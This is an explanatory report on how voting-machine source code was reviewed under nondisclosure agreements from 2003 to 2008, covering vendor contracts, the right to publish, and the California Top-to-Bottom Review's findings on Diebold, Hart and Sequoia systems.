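# Voting-system source code reviews under nondisclosure agreements as a disclosure precedent

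## Why voting-machine code was secret and who was allowed to check it

In 2007 and 2008, officials in California, Florida and Ohio, and a judge in New Jersey, gave outside computer scientists access to the source code of voting machines. Source code is the text that programmers write, which other software turns into the form a machine runs. The companies that made the machines, usually called vendors, treated the code as secret, so the scientists had to accept confidentiality terms to read it. They found serious security flaws and still published reports about them. The reviews are a precedent for other fields in which the public relies on a product whose workings a company keeps secret, such as the testing of AI systems, where developers do not publish some of their evaluation methods.

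Before these reviews, a state's own experts might know a good deal about a voting machine but be free to share only part of it, as happened in Iowa in the 1990s. In the summer of 1996, Wyle Laboratories of Huntsville, Alabama, tested a new electronic voting machine from I-Mark Systems, a small Omaha company. The subcontractor who evaluated the software called it the best voting software they had ever seen and particularly praised its security. Wyle's 336-page report was proprietary.

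On November 6, 1997, Global Election Systems, which had taken over the machine, brought it before the Iowa board that examines voting equipment. One of the examiners was Douglas W. Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa. The machine encrypted its data with DES, a standard method that uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data, so its security depended on how the company created and distributed the keys. Jones told a federal court in 2006 (*Declaration of Dr. Douglas W. Jones*) that he had asked about this and had some trouble getting an answer. Programmers had written a single key into the source code, so every machine had the same one. In Radio Iowa's *High tech voting machines may not be answer to election messes* (2003), Jones compared this to a bank giving all its cards the same PIN.

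Iowa did not approve the machine. The flaw was public, since the board met in open session and its minutes contain the sentence "Currently all machines use the same key." But *Report of Douglas W. Jones, Ph.D. on Behalf of Petitioners* still described the laboratory report as confidential in 2011, fifteen years after Wyle wrote it, and disclosed only what the board had discussed in open session. Jones recalled one or two county officials in the audience at the board's meeting.

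### The machines and their software

A vendor normally sold a whole voting system, with equipment for the polling place and software for the election office. Most of the argument was about the touch-screen machine, or "direct recording electronic" machine, which stores votes in its memory. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) describes how one works. A poll worker gives the voter a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip in it. The voter inserts the card, touches the names of the chosen candidates, checks a summary and confirms. The terminal records the vote and cancels the card so the voter can't reuse it. When the polls close, a poll worker inserts a different card to end the election, and the terminal writes its results to a removable memory card. If the machine prints no paper record, nobody can check the result without relying on the software.

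An optical scanner reads marks that voters make on paper ballots. Its software can also miscount, but officials can recount the ballots by hand.

The third component is the central software at election headquarters, which lays out the ballots before the election and adds up the totals afterwards. Memory cards pass between this computer and the polling places, so the final count depends on all of the equipment and on everyone who handles it. *California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007) puts one vendor's complete system at more than 800,000 lines of code. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, led the team that read the code.

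Experts can learn something about a program without its source code by testing the machine from outside or working backwards from the finished software. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2006 that these methods are harder and more prone to error than reading the source code. Reviewers who have the code can follow a vote through the program, rebuild the software to make it easier to test, and run tools that search for common programming mistakes.

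### Trade secrets and contracts

Vendors regarded their source code as a trade secret, information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors lack it. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so a vendor that shows its code to an outsider wants a nondisclosure agreement. This is a contract in which the outsider promises not to reveal the information except as the contract allows.

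Vendors also said that disclosure would make their systems less secure. Hall noted that computer scientists had long rejected secrecy as a basis for security, but he accepted part of the vendors' argument. Voting software had to be recertified after any change, so an election office might be unable to fix a flaw quickly. Publishing the flaw would then arguably help attackers more than defenders.

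Contracts extended the secrecy to the vendors' customers. In 2007 Hall analysed 55 contracts between vendors and state or local election offices. He used whatever contracts he could get, so they are evidence of what vendors asked for and sometimes obtained, but not of how often. Some clauses prohibited analysis of the system. One vendor, Diebold, told Alameda County, California, that it did not ordinarily give customers its source code, and the standard contract of another, ES&S, prohibited customers from using the code at all. Two ES&S contracts made their own terms confidential. Some contracts capped damages except for breaches of confidentiality, which Hall thought would frighten officials into withholding more than they had to.

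States could bargain for better terms than counties. Utah's 2006 contract with Diebold provided for an independent security review of the source code by a reviewer acceptable to the state. Ohio's master contract allowed the state to take the code out of escrow (deposit with a third party) for temporary audits and tests. Alameda County was the only local government Hall knew of with a comparable right, which it had negotiated with another vendor, Sequoia. That right applied only if votes went wrong without explanation and a court or the Secretary of State called for a review.

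### The testing laboratories

Officials who could not read the code relied on certification, the official approval of a system for use in elections. Congressional staff described the process in *Testing and Certification for Voting Equipment* (2004), the record of a June hearing of the House Committee on Science. The Federal Election Commission had issued voluntary standards in 1990 and revised them in 2002, and some states made them mandatory. A private association of state election directors accredited three laboratories, known as Independent Testing Authorities. Wyle tested hardware, and CIBER and SysTest tested software. The association listed the systems that passed as qualified, and a state could then examine them against its own law.

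Congress had voted in the Help America Vote Act of 2002 to replace this arrangement and give the job to a new federal commission. But in fiscal 2004, states were receiving $2.3 billion for new machines while the testing was still essentially what it had been before the act.

The laboratories tested whether equipment could withstand its environment, count accurately and resist tampering. The security standards were vague, and two laboratories did not have to test the same feature in the same way. A *New York Times* editorial reprinted in the House Committee on Science record pointed out that the standards exempted off-the-shelf commercial software, such as the operating system, from examination. *Testimony of Michael I. Shamos* (2004) states that the laboratories did not test for viruses, which were the vendor's responsibility. Shamos, a computer scientist and lawyer at Carnegie Mellon University,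 had examined more than 100 voting systems, most of them for Pennsylvania and Texas.

Vendors chose the laboratory and paid it. The congressional staff observed that this is normal in product testing, but SysTest's president acknowledged the risk of a conflict of interest. Shamos thought adding laboratories would not help by itself, because vendors would take their business to the most lenient one. He wanted the states to pay and the vendors to have no say in choosing the laboratory.

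The public learned only that a system had passed. The vendor received the detailed results, which could run to hundreds of pages, and the laboratories told reporters that their contracts with the manufacturers bound them to secrecy, according to a 2004 news story redistributed by the mailing list Information Security News. California's Secretary of State, Kevin Shelley, could not get two companies testing his state's machines to answer basic questions. The election directors' association warned on its website that the laboratories "DO NOT and WILL NOT respond to outside inquiries".

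State examiners were in a better position, at least in Iowa, where Jones had read the Wyle report. It is less clear how much examiners elsewhere could see and what they had signed. The campaign group Black Box Voting alleged in *Voting System Examiners Blocked From Telling What They Know?* that examiners in several states had signed nondisclosure agreements directly with vendors that might prevent them from reporting a flaw even to the secretary of state who had hired them. The group had obtained one set of Diebold's terms and was still requesting the agreements themselves.

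### What the laboratories missed

The first detailed public check of a vendor's code happened by accident. Global Election Systems, which Diebold bought in 2002, had left source code on an internet server that anyone could open. Bev Harris, an activist, announced the discovery. Four computer scientists, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, then read the 49,609 lines of code for Diebold's touch-screen terminal. They had signed no nondisclosure agreement, and they published their findings in July 2003.

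The single key that Jones had criticised in 1997 was still there. Kohno and colleagues also found that the terminal could not cryptographically distinguish a genuine smartcard from a homemade one. A voter could program a card that imitated a real one but ignored the command to cancel itself, and use it to vote repeatedly. A similar card would let a voter end the election early. Terminals that sent results over a network did not verify who was receiving them. The researchers added that the most serious attacks open to an outsider did not require the source code, which weakens the vendors' claim that secrecy kept the machines safe.

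The study was limited because the code dated from April 2002, the central software was missing, and the researchers had to guess at some election procedures. Maryland, which had just bought the machines, hired two companies, SAIC and RABA Technologies, to review them again, and Ohio hired a third, Compuware. The companies had newer versions and found that many of the problems remained. RABA's red team, a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, carried out some of the attacks in a mock election. It altered smartcards so that one person could vote more than once, and it reordered the ballot so that votes went to the wrong candidates.

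In January 2004 RABA also reported a new flaw that let anyone overwrite any file on a terminal by inserting a memory card with an update file and restarting the machine. Maryland promised to act on the urgent recommendations but, according to Jones, said little about the general ones, which covered this flaw. In May 2006 Harri Hursti showed that the flaw remained and was worse than RABA had thought. That year a research team that had studied the same model of terminal wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker that, as far as they knew, every independent analysis of it had found serious problems.

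The federal laboratories had passed these machines even though every machine shared the same key, a more obvious flaw than the subtle bugs that reviewers can miss. Jones cites an experiment on such bugs by Ka-Ping Yee, who wrote a voting program of under 500 lines, planted three bugs in it and sent it to six security experts with a warning that it contained some. All six missed the same bug. But the California review of 2007 found elementary mistakes in the products of three vendors, and Blaze wrote afterwards that he was "at a loss to explain how any of them survived" certification.

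Shamos's criticism of the laboratories perhaps carries more weight because he defended electronic voting. He told Congress in 2004 that no one had verified any case of vote tampering on electronic voting machines since their introduction in the late 1970s. In 2011 he was Pennsylvania's expert in a lawsuit over machines that the old laboratories had passed. Jones records that in that case too, Shamos called the laboratory system before 2007 "dysfunctional".

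### From leaked code to commissioned reviews

Four vendors dominated the market: Diebold Election Systems, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), Sequoia Voting Systems, and Hart InterCivic. Diebold Election Systems renamed itself Premier Election Solutions in August 2007. ES&S bought Premier in 2009, and Dominion Voting Systems acquired Premier's main assets in 2010 after an antitrust suit. Dominion bought Sequoia the same year. ES&S and Hart InterCivic kept their names.

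The main examinations came in this order:

- **July 2003.** The Johns Hopkins group publishes its study of the leaked Diebold code, with no agreement of any kind.
- **2003–04.** Maryland commissions the SAIC and RABA reviews of its Diebold machines.
- **2006–07.** After a disputed congressional race in November 2006, Florida has a university team review ES&S code, and later Diebold code. The Diebold report, SAIT Laboratory's *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software*, has a public part and confidential appendices.
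- **Summer 2007.** California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissions the Top-to-Bottom Review from the University of California. Forty-two researchers examine Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems.
- **December 2007.** Ohio publishes EVEREST, its study of the ES&S, Premier and Hart systems in use there.
- **2008.** A New Jersey judge lets experts in a lawsuit examine Sequoia machines under a protective order, which limits what they may reveal.

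The Johns Hopkins group could publish freely because Global had been careless with its files, and no state could plan on that. In 2006, Hall suggested letting only qualified experts read the code, under contract, but requiring that everything they wrote about it be public and unredacted. The reviews of 2007 and 2008 restricted access in this way but compromised on full publication. Confidential review does not by itself give the public findings it can use. Wyle's subcontractor had also read secret code in confidence in 1996, and the public got nothing from it beyond a few remarks at a meeting in Iowa.

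## Settling access and the right to publish before the review begins

The terms that the parties agree on before anyone opens the code largely determine whether a confidential review ends in a public report. Once the reviewers find something embarrassing, the vendor has a much stronger reason to fight publication, and the reviewers have already signed the nondisclosure agreement. So a state that commissions a review has to decide early how it will get the code, who will promise secrecy to whom, and what the promise covers. It also has to settle what the report may discuss, who reads it first, when it comes out, and who pays if the vendor sues.

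### Getting the code

A vendor would rather not hand over its code, and if it must, it wants a say in who reads it. Reviewers need early access to the complete code for the version in use. Relying on the vendor's consent is the weakest way to get it, because a vendor that can refuse can also set conditions.

California could rely on its power over certification. In an order on ES&S's optical scanners, the California Secretary of State (2007) cited section 19222 of the state's Elections Code, which requires the office to review approved voting systems periodically. In the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* of May 9 (California Secretary of State, 2007), Secretary Debra Bowen explained that state law, and the agreements many vendors had signed to get certified, also let her examine a system at any time at the vendor's expense. If a vendor refused, she could immediately begin withdrawing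 its certification.

A vendor could also submit a replacement system if it had federal approval and reached the state by July 1. A vendor that did neither risked losing certification or keeping it only under harsh conditions. Those conditions might require counties to reserve touch-screen machines for disabled voters and check every electronic vote by hand against the paper record. Few counties seem likely to pay for touch-screen machines on those terms.

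ES&S nevertheless refused to supply the source code for InkaVote Plus, the system used in Los Angeles County. In a June 21 press release, quoted in MapCruzin's *California Electronic Voting Machines in Question*, Bowen announced that she was seeking the copy held in escrow, a step her office called unprecedented. On August 3 she rescinded the system's approval because ES&S had not met the conditions attached to it in 2006. The company eventually submitted the system, but according to a later order of the California Secretary of State, it was by then too late for a review under the University of California contract or by experts the university's investigators had chosen. Other reviewers reported on InkaVote Plus in October, and Bowen approved it with conditions in January 2008. Her power over certification got the system reviewed, but ES&S's delay affected who reviewed it.

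A state without that power may have it under its purchase contract. Hall's study of such contracts is the best guide to what vendors would sign. Most of the 55 contracts he studied came from the California Voter Foundation, the Brennan Center for Justice, a California state board and Black Box Voting's archive. He read them all, then pulled out every passage containing words such as "confidential", "escrow" or "benchmark" and compared the passages by vendor and date. Some contracts had pages missing. The state board withheld two exhibits in Solano County's Diebold contract because they were labeled trade secrets.

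Small differences in wording matter a good deal in these contracts. Utah's reviewer had to be acceptable only to the state, while Alameda County's also had to be acceptable to Sequoia and sign its confidentiality agreement, though Sequoia would bear the cost. Hall also quotes Michigan's 2004 contract with Diebold, which let the state or its agent obtain "the software" for analysis and testing. The clause does not mention source code, so a vendor could have argued that the finished program was enough. Ohio could take code out of escrow for audits, but also if the vendor failed to correct a bug or had already made the code generally available to other users.

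The last route is a court order, which brought the code to the experts in New Jersey in 2008.

Whoever commissions the review must also arrange the funding. Bowen's office estimated that the project would cost $1.8 million, or about $262,000 per system, and planned to split the cost of reviewing each system equally between its vendor and federal election funds. Vendors were used to paying for tests, but the university chose the testers for this review.

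### Who signs with whom

The vendor wants everyone who sees its code to promise secrecy, preferably in an agreement the vendor can enforce itself. Reviewers are better off making that promise to the body that commissioned the review, because that body wants to hear the findings and has lawyers, which an individual professor may not have.

State examiners apparently often dealt with vendors alone. In February 2006, Black Box Voting complained that secretaries of state had left examiners to negotiate their own terms, and that some examiners had simply signed what the vendor's attorneys gave them. The group said the Diebold terms it had obtained required silence even under a subpoena or court order, but it paraphrased the terms without printing them. Such a requirement would have been unusually severe, because confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosure that the law compels.

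Its remedy was for the secretary of state to sign with the vendor and contract separately with the examiner. Nothing in the examiner's contract could then stop a report from reaching the official who had asked for it.

California's arrangement was similar. Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review* describes an agreement between two public bodies, the Secretary of State and the University of California, under which the university assembled the teams. Each reviewer also had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, as did any county official who wanted to watch parts of the work closed to the public. The May announcement does not identify the other party to these agreements. This matters because a reviewer who signed directly with Sequoia would have been in a weaker position than one who signed with the state.

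The public could at least read the main terms. The California Secretary of State posted the contract with the university's Regents on the review's web page, along with the teams' security plans. Florida also posted the document that governed its review. For the earlier state examiners, outsiders had to file public records requests to learn whether an agreement existed.

### What counts as confidential

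When vendors chose the definition of confidential information, they made it very broad. The contracts in Hall's collection covered oral communications, "know-how" picked up while using the system, training materials and, in some cases, ballots. Diebold's 2001 contract with Alaska treated the price of each machine as a trade secret. A reviewer who accepted a definition like that would need permission to write almost anything about the machine.

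Reviewers want the definition of confidential information limited to what is actually secret, with exceptions for what is already public. Some purchase contracts had such exceptions, covering information that was in the public domain, that the vendor had disclosed itself, or that the customer had developed independently. These exceptions matter in a security review because the same flaws recur. Without them, the agreement could stop a reviewer who found a flaw in the code from mentioning it, even if an earlier team had already published it.

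The California Secretary of State's *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* (2007) uses two categories of information. Information, such as source code, is "proprietary" if the vendor and the Secretary of State agree that it is. It is "sensitive" if it concerns the attacks, the testing or the reports. Under this definition, a vendor could not make information proprietary just by labeling it so. The "sensitive" category protected information that the state and the reviewers had produced themselves and that a vendor had no claim to own. But the plan governed how people handled material during the tests, and the reviewers' nondisclosure agreements may have defined the terms differently.

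Bowen's office said that the law barred it from releasing anything proprietary or containing trade secrets, a limit she could not negotiate away. That limit is hard to apply to a finding that reveals something about the code without reproducing any of it, such as a statement that every machine in the country has the same password. Vendors had reason to call such a statement confidential, and reviewers could reply that the public needed to know it. An agreement that does not settle whether such findings can be published postpones the dispute until reviewers have one to report.

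### What the report may discuss

A vendor can give reviewers all of its code and still avoid a damaging report if it controls which subjects the report may cover. Hart's contracts prohibited customers from publishing the results of "benchmark tests" on any of its software, and some ES&S contracts did the same for the Oracle database inside the ES&S product. Hall pointed out that the contracts did not define the term, so it might cover almost any test of performance or behaviour under stress.

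Vendors had a fair complaint about the scope of California's review. Bowen published draft criteria for comment on March 22, 2007, and all four large vendors responded. The draft relied partly on standards that no law explicitly required existing machines to meet. After the comments, she dropped those standards and used the 2002 federal standards for security and accuracy, which state law already imposed.

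However, she kept the search for flaws broad. The red teams were to do open-ended research with the complete source code and to consider well-funded attackers and even insiders at the vendor. The contract also specified which products and versions the teams would examine, but it gave no version number for one Sequoia printer, and the reviewers worked on the version that arrived.

In Florida a vendor tried to restrict the subject much more tightly. In November 2006, touch-screen machines from ES&S in Sarasota County recorded about 18,000 ballots with no choice in a congressional race that the Republican won by 369 votes. The state engaged a team led by Alec Yasinsac of Florida State University to find out whether the software was responsible. On December 15, Steven Pearson, a vice president of ES&S, sent a three-page letter to David Drury, who ran the state's voting-system certification office.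 The Brad Blog published the letter the following March in *BREAKING FL-13*.

Pearson wanted the reviewers to determine only whether the software contained code that had "directly and conclusively" caused votes in that race to go missing. If they found no conclusive evidence, they did not need to write anything else. They were also to assume that nobody had tampered with the machines or broken the chain of custody, and to make no statements on a long list of subjects.

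Hall (2007), in *New Memo from ES&S on FL CD-13 Source Code Review*, checked the list against the report the team had published in February. The main points compare as follows.

| ES&S wanted no statements about | What the report contained |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | A section of about ten pages on security problems, including how a virus could spread |
| How the system used, built or stored passwords | An appendix on passwords that were easy to guess and identical on every machine of the type in the country |
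| "Potential" situations | A fault that would make the program call itself endlessly and probably crash the machine |
| Style and structure of the code | Complaints that the code was hard to read and that its structure invited errors |
| Cryptography | Little, apart from a point that implied some check values were easy to forge |
| Other elections | Brief comparisons with other races and counties |
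| Whether touch-screen machines suit elections | No verdict, but a note that paper records help with audits |
| ES&S's engineering practices | Nothing, in Hall's reading |

The passage on passwords is the clearest breach of the list. The team called the password mechanisms "poorly conceived and poorly implemented". Several passwords had only three letters. Programmers had written the passwords into the code, so changing them meant replacing the machine's software. Anyone who programmed a certain plug-in device to identify itself as a factory test unit could bypass every password check, and the machine would then log that the user had typed the correct password.

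Other parts of the report seem to follow the letter more closely. The team said it neither endorsed nor rejected the machine, and that its findings applied only to the missing votes in Sarasota. Hall at first took this partial compliance as a sign that the letter had contained only opening demands, and that ES&S and the state had then agreed on milder terms.

Yasinsac answered for the team in a statement that The Brad Blog's *FL-13* reprinted on March 26. He wrote that no member had seen the letter or heard its terms before or during the review, and that none had ever agreed to them. He said the team was limited only by the official Statement of Work, which the state had posted and which differed significantly from what ES&S wanted. He also said that neither ES&S nor the state had tried to influence the report. Hall added a correction to his post the next day. Only ES&S had signed the letter,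 and the exchange did not reveal whether or how Drury replied.

So the letter is good evidence of what a vendor wanted, but not that the vendor got it. The Statement of Work is more instructive. In the comments under The Brad Blog's article, a reader who signed as David Jefferson defended the Florida team, two of whom had reviewed Diebold code for California with him. He said Yasinsac had worked hard to negotiate full freedom to publish. He also said the Statement of Work still contained words that would nominally have kept vulnerabilities unrelated to the Sarasota race out of the report, but both the team and the state ignored them.

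Jefferson thought the state had little choice, because once it had engaged well-known experts who did not need the work, interfering with them would have caused a bigger scandal than anything they might write. His account of the state's thinking is plausible but partly guesswork, since he was a colleague of people on the team and had not been in the room with the officials. If he was right, the report was frank partly because the reviewers were prominent, and a less prominent reviewer who hoped for another contract would have needed a written guarantee of the same freedom.

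### Who reads it first

Prior review can mean that a vendor checks a draft for factual mistakes or asks for the removal of trade secrets, both of which can improve the report. It can also mean that the vendor attaches a reply, which does the report no harm, or that it must approve the text, which gives it a veto.

Pearson's letter treated access and the right to publish together. ES&S wanted to see any draft, statement or conclusion before the state finished or distributed it. It also wanted to add its own commentary, either attached to the report or "interspersed" through it. Interspersed comments might make it hard for readers to tell whose judgment a paragraph expressed. The state was to destroy all copies of any document that broke the terms.

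Customers had sometimes accepted clauses nearly as restrictive. San Bernardino County's 2003 contract with Sequoia prohibited either side from issuing news releases or public announcements arising from their relationship without the other's written approval. Hall found this less troubling than a clause that bound only the county, but the two might have had much the same effect on a county that later wanted to announce the results of a security review.

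In California the draft went to the Secretary of State "to review and evaluate", and the May announcement makes no provision for vendors to read it first. However, when the state posted the red teams' reports at the end of July 2007, it held back the source code reports until it had made sure they did not inadvertently disclose security-sensitive information.

Neither the May announcement nor the contract clause reproduced in the red team's security plan settles who owned the reports or whether the Secretary could have changed their wording. The scientists who reviewed Sequoia did speak for themselves, however. In *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) described the opinions as solely their own. Such a statement is also useful to a commissioning body, because it lets an official publish harsh findings without adopting every one of them.

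### When it comes out

The state wants to publish when it is ready to announce what it will do, and the vendor wants time to prepare an answer. Reviewers can accept some delay, but they need a date after which they can publish without anyone's consent.

The California contract set a time limit on confidentiality. A clause that the Secretary of State quoted in the security plan prohibited the investigators, reviewers and accessibility expert from telling any third party about the procedures, progress or findings of the review, or releasing a draft. The ban lasted until 45 days after they submitted the final report, or until the Secretary of State made the report public, "whichever is sooner".

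This clause was strict, covering even how the review was going, but it expired automatically. Blaze and his colleagues delivered the Sequoia report on July 20, so if Bowen had published nothing, the clause would have stopped binding them on September 3. Their separate promises about proprietary material would still have applied, and the clause does not state whether they could then have published the report itself or only discussed their findings. The expiry was never tested, since Bowen had the red teams' reports online in time for a public hearing on July 30 and announced her decisions on August 3.

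The vendors' own contracts show that they could accept fixed periods. Most of the contracts Hall collected required an election office to notify the vendor before releasing documents under public records law. Some required notice as soon as a request came in, and others required at least 10, 15 or 20 business days' notice. Hall saw no reason for so much variation. He suggested basing the wait on the material requested and how close the election was, with small but crucial requests near an election answered fastest.

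If the end date is fixed, a late start shortens the review. Bowen had planned for testing to begin in the week of May 14 and for the whole review to end by the end of July. On May 16 she told county officials that there was "always paperwork and final issues to resolve", according to notes of the call by their association, CACEO (2007). She would not tell them which vendors had supplied equipment, because vendors were still choosing between submitting an existing system and a new one. The Sequoia code team started on May 31 but did not receive the code until June 7, which left just over six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines. The team did not try to read every line, which Blaze and colleagues blamed on both the limited time and "other constraints imposed on us by the terms of the review". Ohio's reviewers also lost time to negotiations later that year.

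A commissioning body could avoid some of this by counting the review period from the day the complete code arrives. California promised in its announcement that each team would have at least three weeks to examine a system and draft its report. This minimum protected the reviewers from the worst case, but it is very little time for a system of this size.

### Who pays if the vendor sues

A right to publish is less useful to a reviewer who might have to pay personally to defend it in court. Vendors want a penalty large enough to deter leaks, so some purchase contracts leave damages uncapped. An election office could at least share that risk with its insurers and taxpayers, but an academic who had signed a vendor's form alone could not.

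For that reason, Black Box Voting asked whether states had indemnified their examiners, agreeing to cover the cost if a vendor claimed damages. The group argued that the secretary of state had a duty to protect examiners from retaliation. It did not establish which states had indemnified them.

Some Florida counties had obtained a narrower protection in their contracts with Sequoia, under which the county's elections supervisor would not be liable for damages if state public records law led to the disclosure of the company's materials. This protected officials who released existing documents, but not outside experts who wrote new ones. In California, neither the May announcement nor the red team's security plan mentions who would have defended a reviewer against a vendor. The obvious compromise is for the commissioning body to indemnify reviewers who keep to the agreed terms and leave liable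 those who deliberately break them. The vendor still has a remedy against someone who leaks its code, and a reviewer who publishes an unwelcome finding within the rules does not have to pay for the lawsuit.

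## How the California reviewers worked and what they found

California's reviewers had about two months. The state had moved its 2008 presidential primary up to February 5, and state law required six months' notice before the Secretary of State could withdraw a voting system's approval, so Secretary of State Debra Bowen had to announce her decisions by August 3, 2007. At the public hearing on July 30, she said time was her one regret about the project, according to The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*.

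### The teams

The review had two principal investigators, both computer scientists. Matt Bishop of the University of California, Davis, oversaw the red teams and the accessibility tests. David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, oversaw the source code and document reviews, according to his *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, the slides from a talk he gave soon afterwards. Bowen's office had asked for both people who knew voting machines and security specialists who had never studied one.

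The 42 researchers examined the systems in four ways. Source code teams searched the programs for weaknesses that someone could use to change votes, results or the machines' logs. Red teams tried to break into working machines. Documentation teams read the vendors' manuals and the testing laboratories' reports. The plan also called for a small accessibility team, headed by the engineer Noel Runyan, to observe volunteers with a range of disabilities casting test votes.

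Bowen listed eight certified systems in May, but the university's teams examined only three: Diebold's GEMS and AccuVote equipment, version 6.2.1 of Hart's system, and Sequoia's WinEDS with its touch-screen machines and scanners. Each of the three included polling-place machines and central software.

The teams were small. Eight people read Sequoia's code in Berkeley, and six read Diebold's at Princeton. Four read Hart's in Palo Alto after helping the Berkeley group during its first weeks. Eight researchers from UC Santa Barbara attacked the Sequoia machines, while another team of eight had to cover both Diebold and Hart. Bowen's office named three experts for the red teams in May, but two of them, including Harri Hursti, are not on the final list of reviewers it published.

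### The locked rooms

The Sequoia code team left the fullest account of its working conditions. From May 31 to June 7, while waiting for the code, the team set up its computers and a shared website for notes. Blaze and colleagues worked in a small, windowless room on the Berkeley campus with a monitored alarm, a safe, and locks that the building's master key did not open. Nobody outside the project could enter, including cleaners. The team kept the code on external drives and locked them in the safe whenever the room was empty. The Secretary of State supplied the computers, which were networked to each other but not to the internet or the university. Blaze recalled that the ventilation never quite worked, so colds spread through the team.

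The voting machines were in another secure room, at the Secretary of State's office in Sacramento, mainly for the red teams. The Secretary of State's security plan for that room allowed computers with red labels to hold source code and draft reports, and computers with green labels to connect to the internet. No cable could join the two groups. A disk that had carried software from a green computer to a red one had to be securely wiped before it went back into a green one. Reviewers could discuss an attack with colleagues elsewhere by telephone, but they could not send its details over the internet, even encrypted.

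These precautions protected the vendors but made the work harder. The Sequoia code team in Berkeley had no machines on which to test likely flaws. It also lacked a full build environment, the tools and settings that turn source code into a working program, so it largely had to work without being able to rebuild the software. Hall had counted that ability among the main advantages of having the source code. The team relied on close cooperation with the Santa Barbara red team, which had the machines.

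Missing documents were a problem for all the teams. The group studying Diebold's documentation received a disc labelled as the company's technical data package, the set of documents that a vendor gives the testing laboratory, but the disc did not contain the proper documents. Two of the packages arrived on July 13, the day evaluation was supposed to stop. Hoke and Kettyle (2007) explain in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* that the team used its last week to analyse almost 1,000 pages. Bishop wrote that the documents came too late to be of any value to the red teams (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). Some software that would have helped never arrived.

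On July 20 the Sequoia code team delivered its report and destroyed all the proprietary material it had received. The red teams' plan required them to give the Secretary of State discs containing their reports and data before wiping their equipment. If a vendor later disputed a finding, the state would have a record of the tests, but the Sequoia code team could no longer consult its copy of the code.

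### Too much code to read

Sequoia's system had the most code of the three, more than 800,000 lines in at least eight programming languages. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour under the best conditions. At that rate, 800,000 lines would take 8,000 hours. The eight-person team had the code for roughly six weeks. If each member had spent 40 hours a week only reading code, the team would have put in about 1,920 hours and covered 24 percent of it.

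The team was more pessimistic and estimated that reading everything would have taken over a year, even if its members had done nothing else. Spread over a year, 1,000 hours is only about 19 hours of reading a week, far less than a 40-hour week. This is plausible, because few people can read code closely for hours on end. At that rate, the team would have covered less than 12 percent of the code in six weeks. Blaze remembered working around the clock by the end, but even 80 hours of reading a week would have left more than half the code unread, and the team also had to run experiments and write a report.

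Reviewers can miss flaws even in code they have read. Blaze and colleagues thought that finding half of all the problems would be a very good result for a manual review by industry standards. They also ran an automatic tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, and it helped. But such tools raise many false alarms, miss most kinds of security mistakes and do not work with every language, so people still had to do most of the work.

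The team therefore did not try to list every flaw. It started from the hypothesis that "the voting system is secure from tampering" and looked for evidence to confirm or refute it. Once the reviewers had strong evidence that someone could probably tamper with one part of the system in a particular way, they moved on to another part. For example, a reviewer who had found several related mistakes in one section of the code did not look there for more of the same type. The team argued that it makes little difference whether an attacker has three methods or thirty if they all have the same effect.

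The reviewers first studied the design to decide where to look. They asked which components relied on which others, whether programs checked the data they received, how the system managed its secret keys, and whether anyone would notice a failure. They then gave the closest reading to the code where a mistake would do the most damage.

This method suits an official deciding whether to approve a system, since a few serious weaknesses can be enough to reject it. It is less useful to a vendor that wants a list of repairs. Sequoia could have fixed every flaw in the report without knowing how many similar ones the reviewers had skipped.

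### How the red teams tested the machines

The Santa Barbara team tested Sequoia's equipment from June 12 to July 10, and later tested ES&S machines for Ohio. *Are Your Votes Really Counted?*, a 2008 paper by Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, describes the team's general method. The paper recommends collecting the machines, source code, installed programs, manuals and any earlier test reports, and having the vendor train the testers. The testers then trace the data through the system, working out which device produces each piece of data, what carries it to the next device, and how that device checks that the data is genuine. They also study the election procedures to see who handles each device and when.

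In California the red teams worked under rules that favoured the attacker. They could not assume that locks, supervision or other local procedures would hinder an attack (Bishop 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). They also had to assume that an attacker knew every detail of the system, including the source code. Vendors later objected that this was unrealistic. But source code sometimes ends up on the internet by accident, as Diebold's had, according to the rules quoted by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*. Blaze and colleagues also thought that a sophisticated attacker could probably duplicate their attacks without the code, though nobody tested this during the review.

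### Sequoia

The code team concluded that Sequoia's system had no reliable way to detect or prevent tampering when it transmitted results or updated its software. The touch-screen machines stored votes on removable cartridges, and the polling-place scanners stored them on memory packs. Poll workers took both to the county office. The memory packs had no cryptographic protection. The cartridges did, but design and programming mistakes made it ineffective. The central software could not reliably detect whether votes had been altered on the way, or even verify that a cartridge came from the right machine.

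Much of the trouble came from the keys, nearly all of which Sequoia's programmers had built permanently into the system. The keys were apparently identical in all the hardware the company shipped, so anyone who obtained similar equipment, even in another state, could extract the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system. A county could not simply change its keys after a leak. Vigna and colleagues noted that replacing the key that protected the vote data would require changing the machine's software and having the system certified again. Jones had criticised essentially the same flaw in I-Mark's machine in 1997.

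Wagner showed in his talk that Sequoia had invented its own way of encrypting passwords, which was to add the same three letters to the end of each one. The code team wrote that it "could not find a single instance of correctly used cryptography" that achieved its apparent purpose.

The red team's tests on real machines made the findings more convincing. The team built a doctored cartridge that replaced a touch-screen machine's software without any noticeable sign. It also wrote software that could detect when officials were running their pre-election accuracy test, so a machine could pass the test and then miscount votes in the election.

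Some of the company's assurances were also wrong. According to Sequoia's documentation, the touch-screen machine's software was in read-only memory, but the red team found it on a memory card that was easy to overwrite. Sequoia's representatives had called one of the machine's counters tamper-proof, but the software included a command for setting it. The reviewers could check these claims because they had both the machines and the code.

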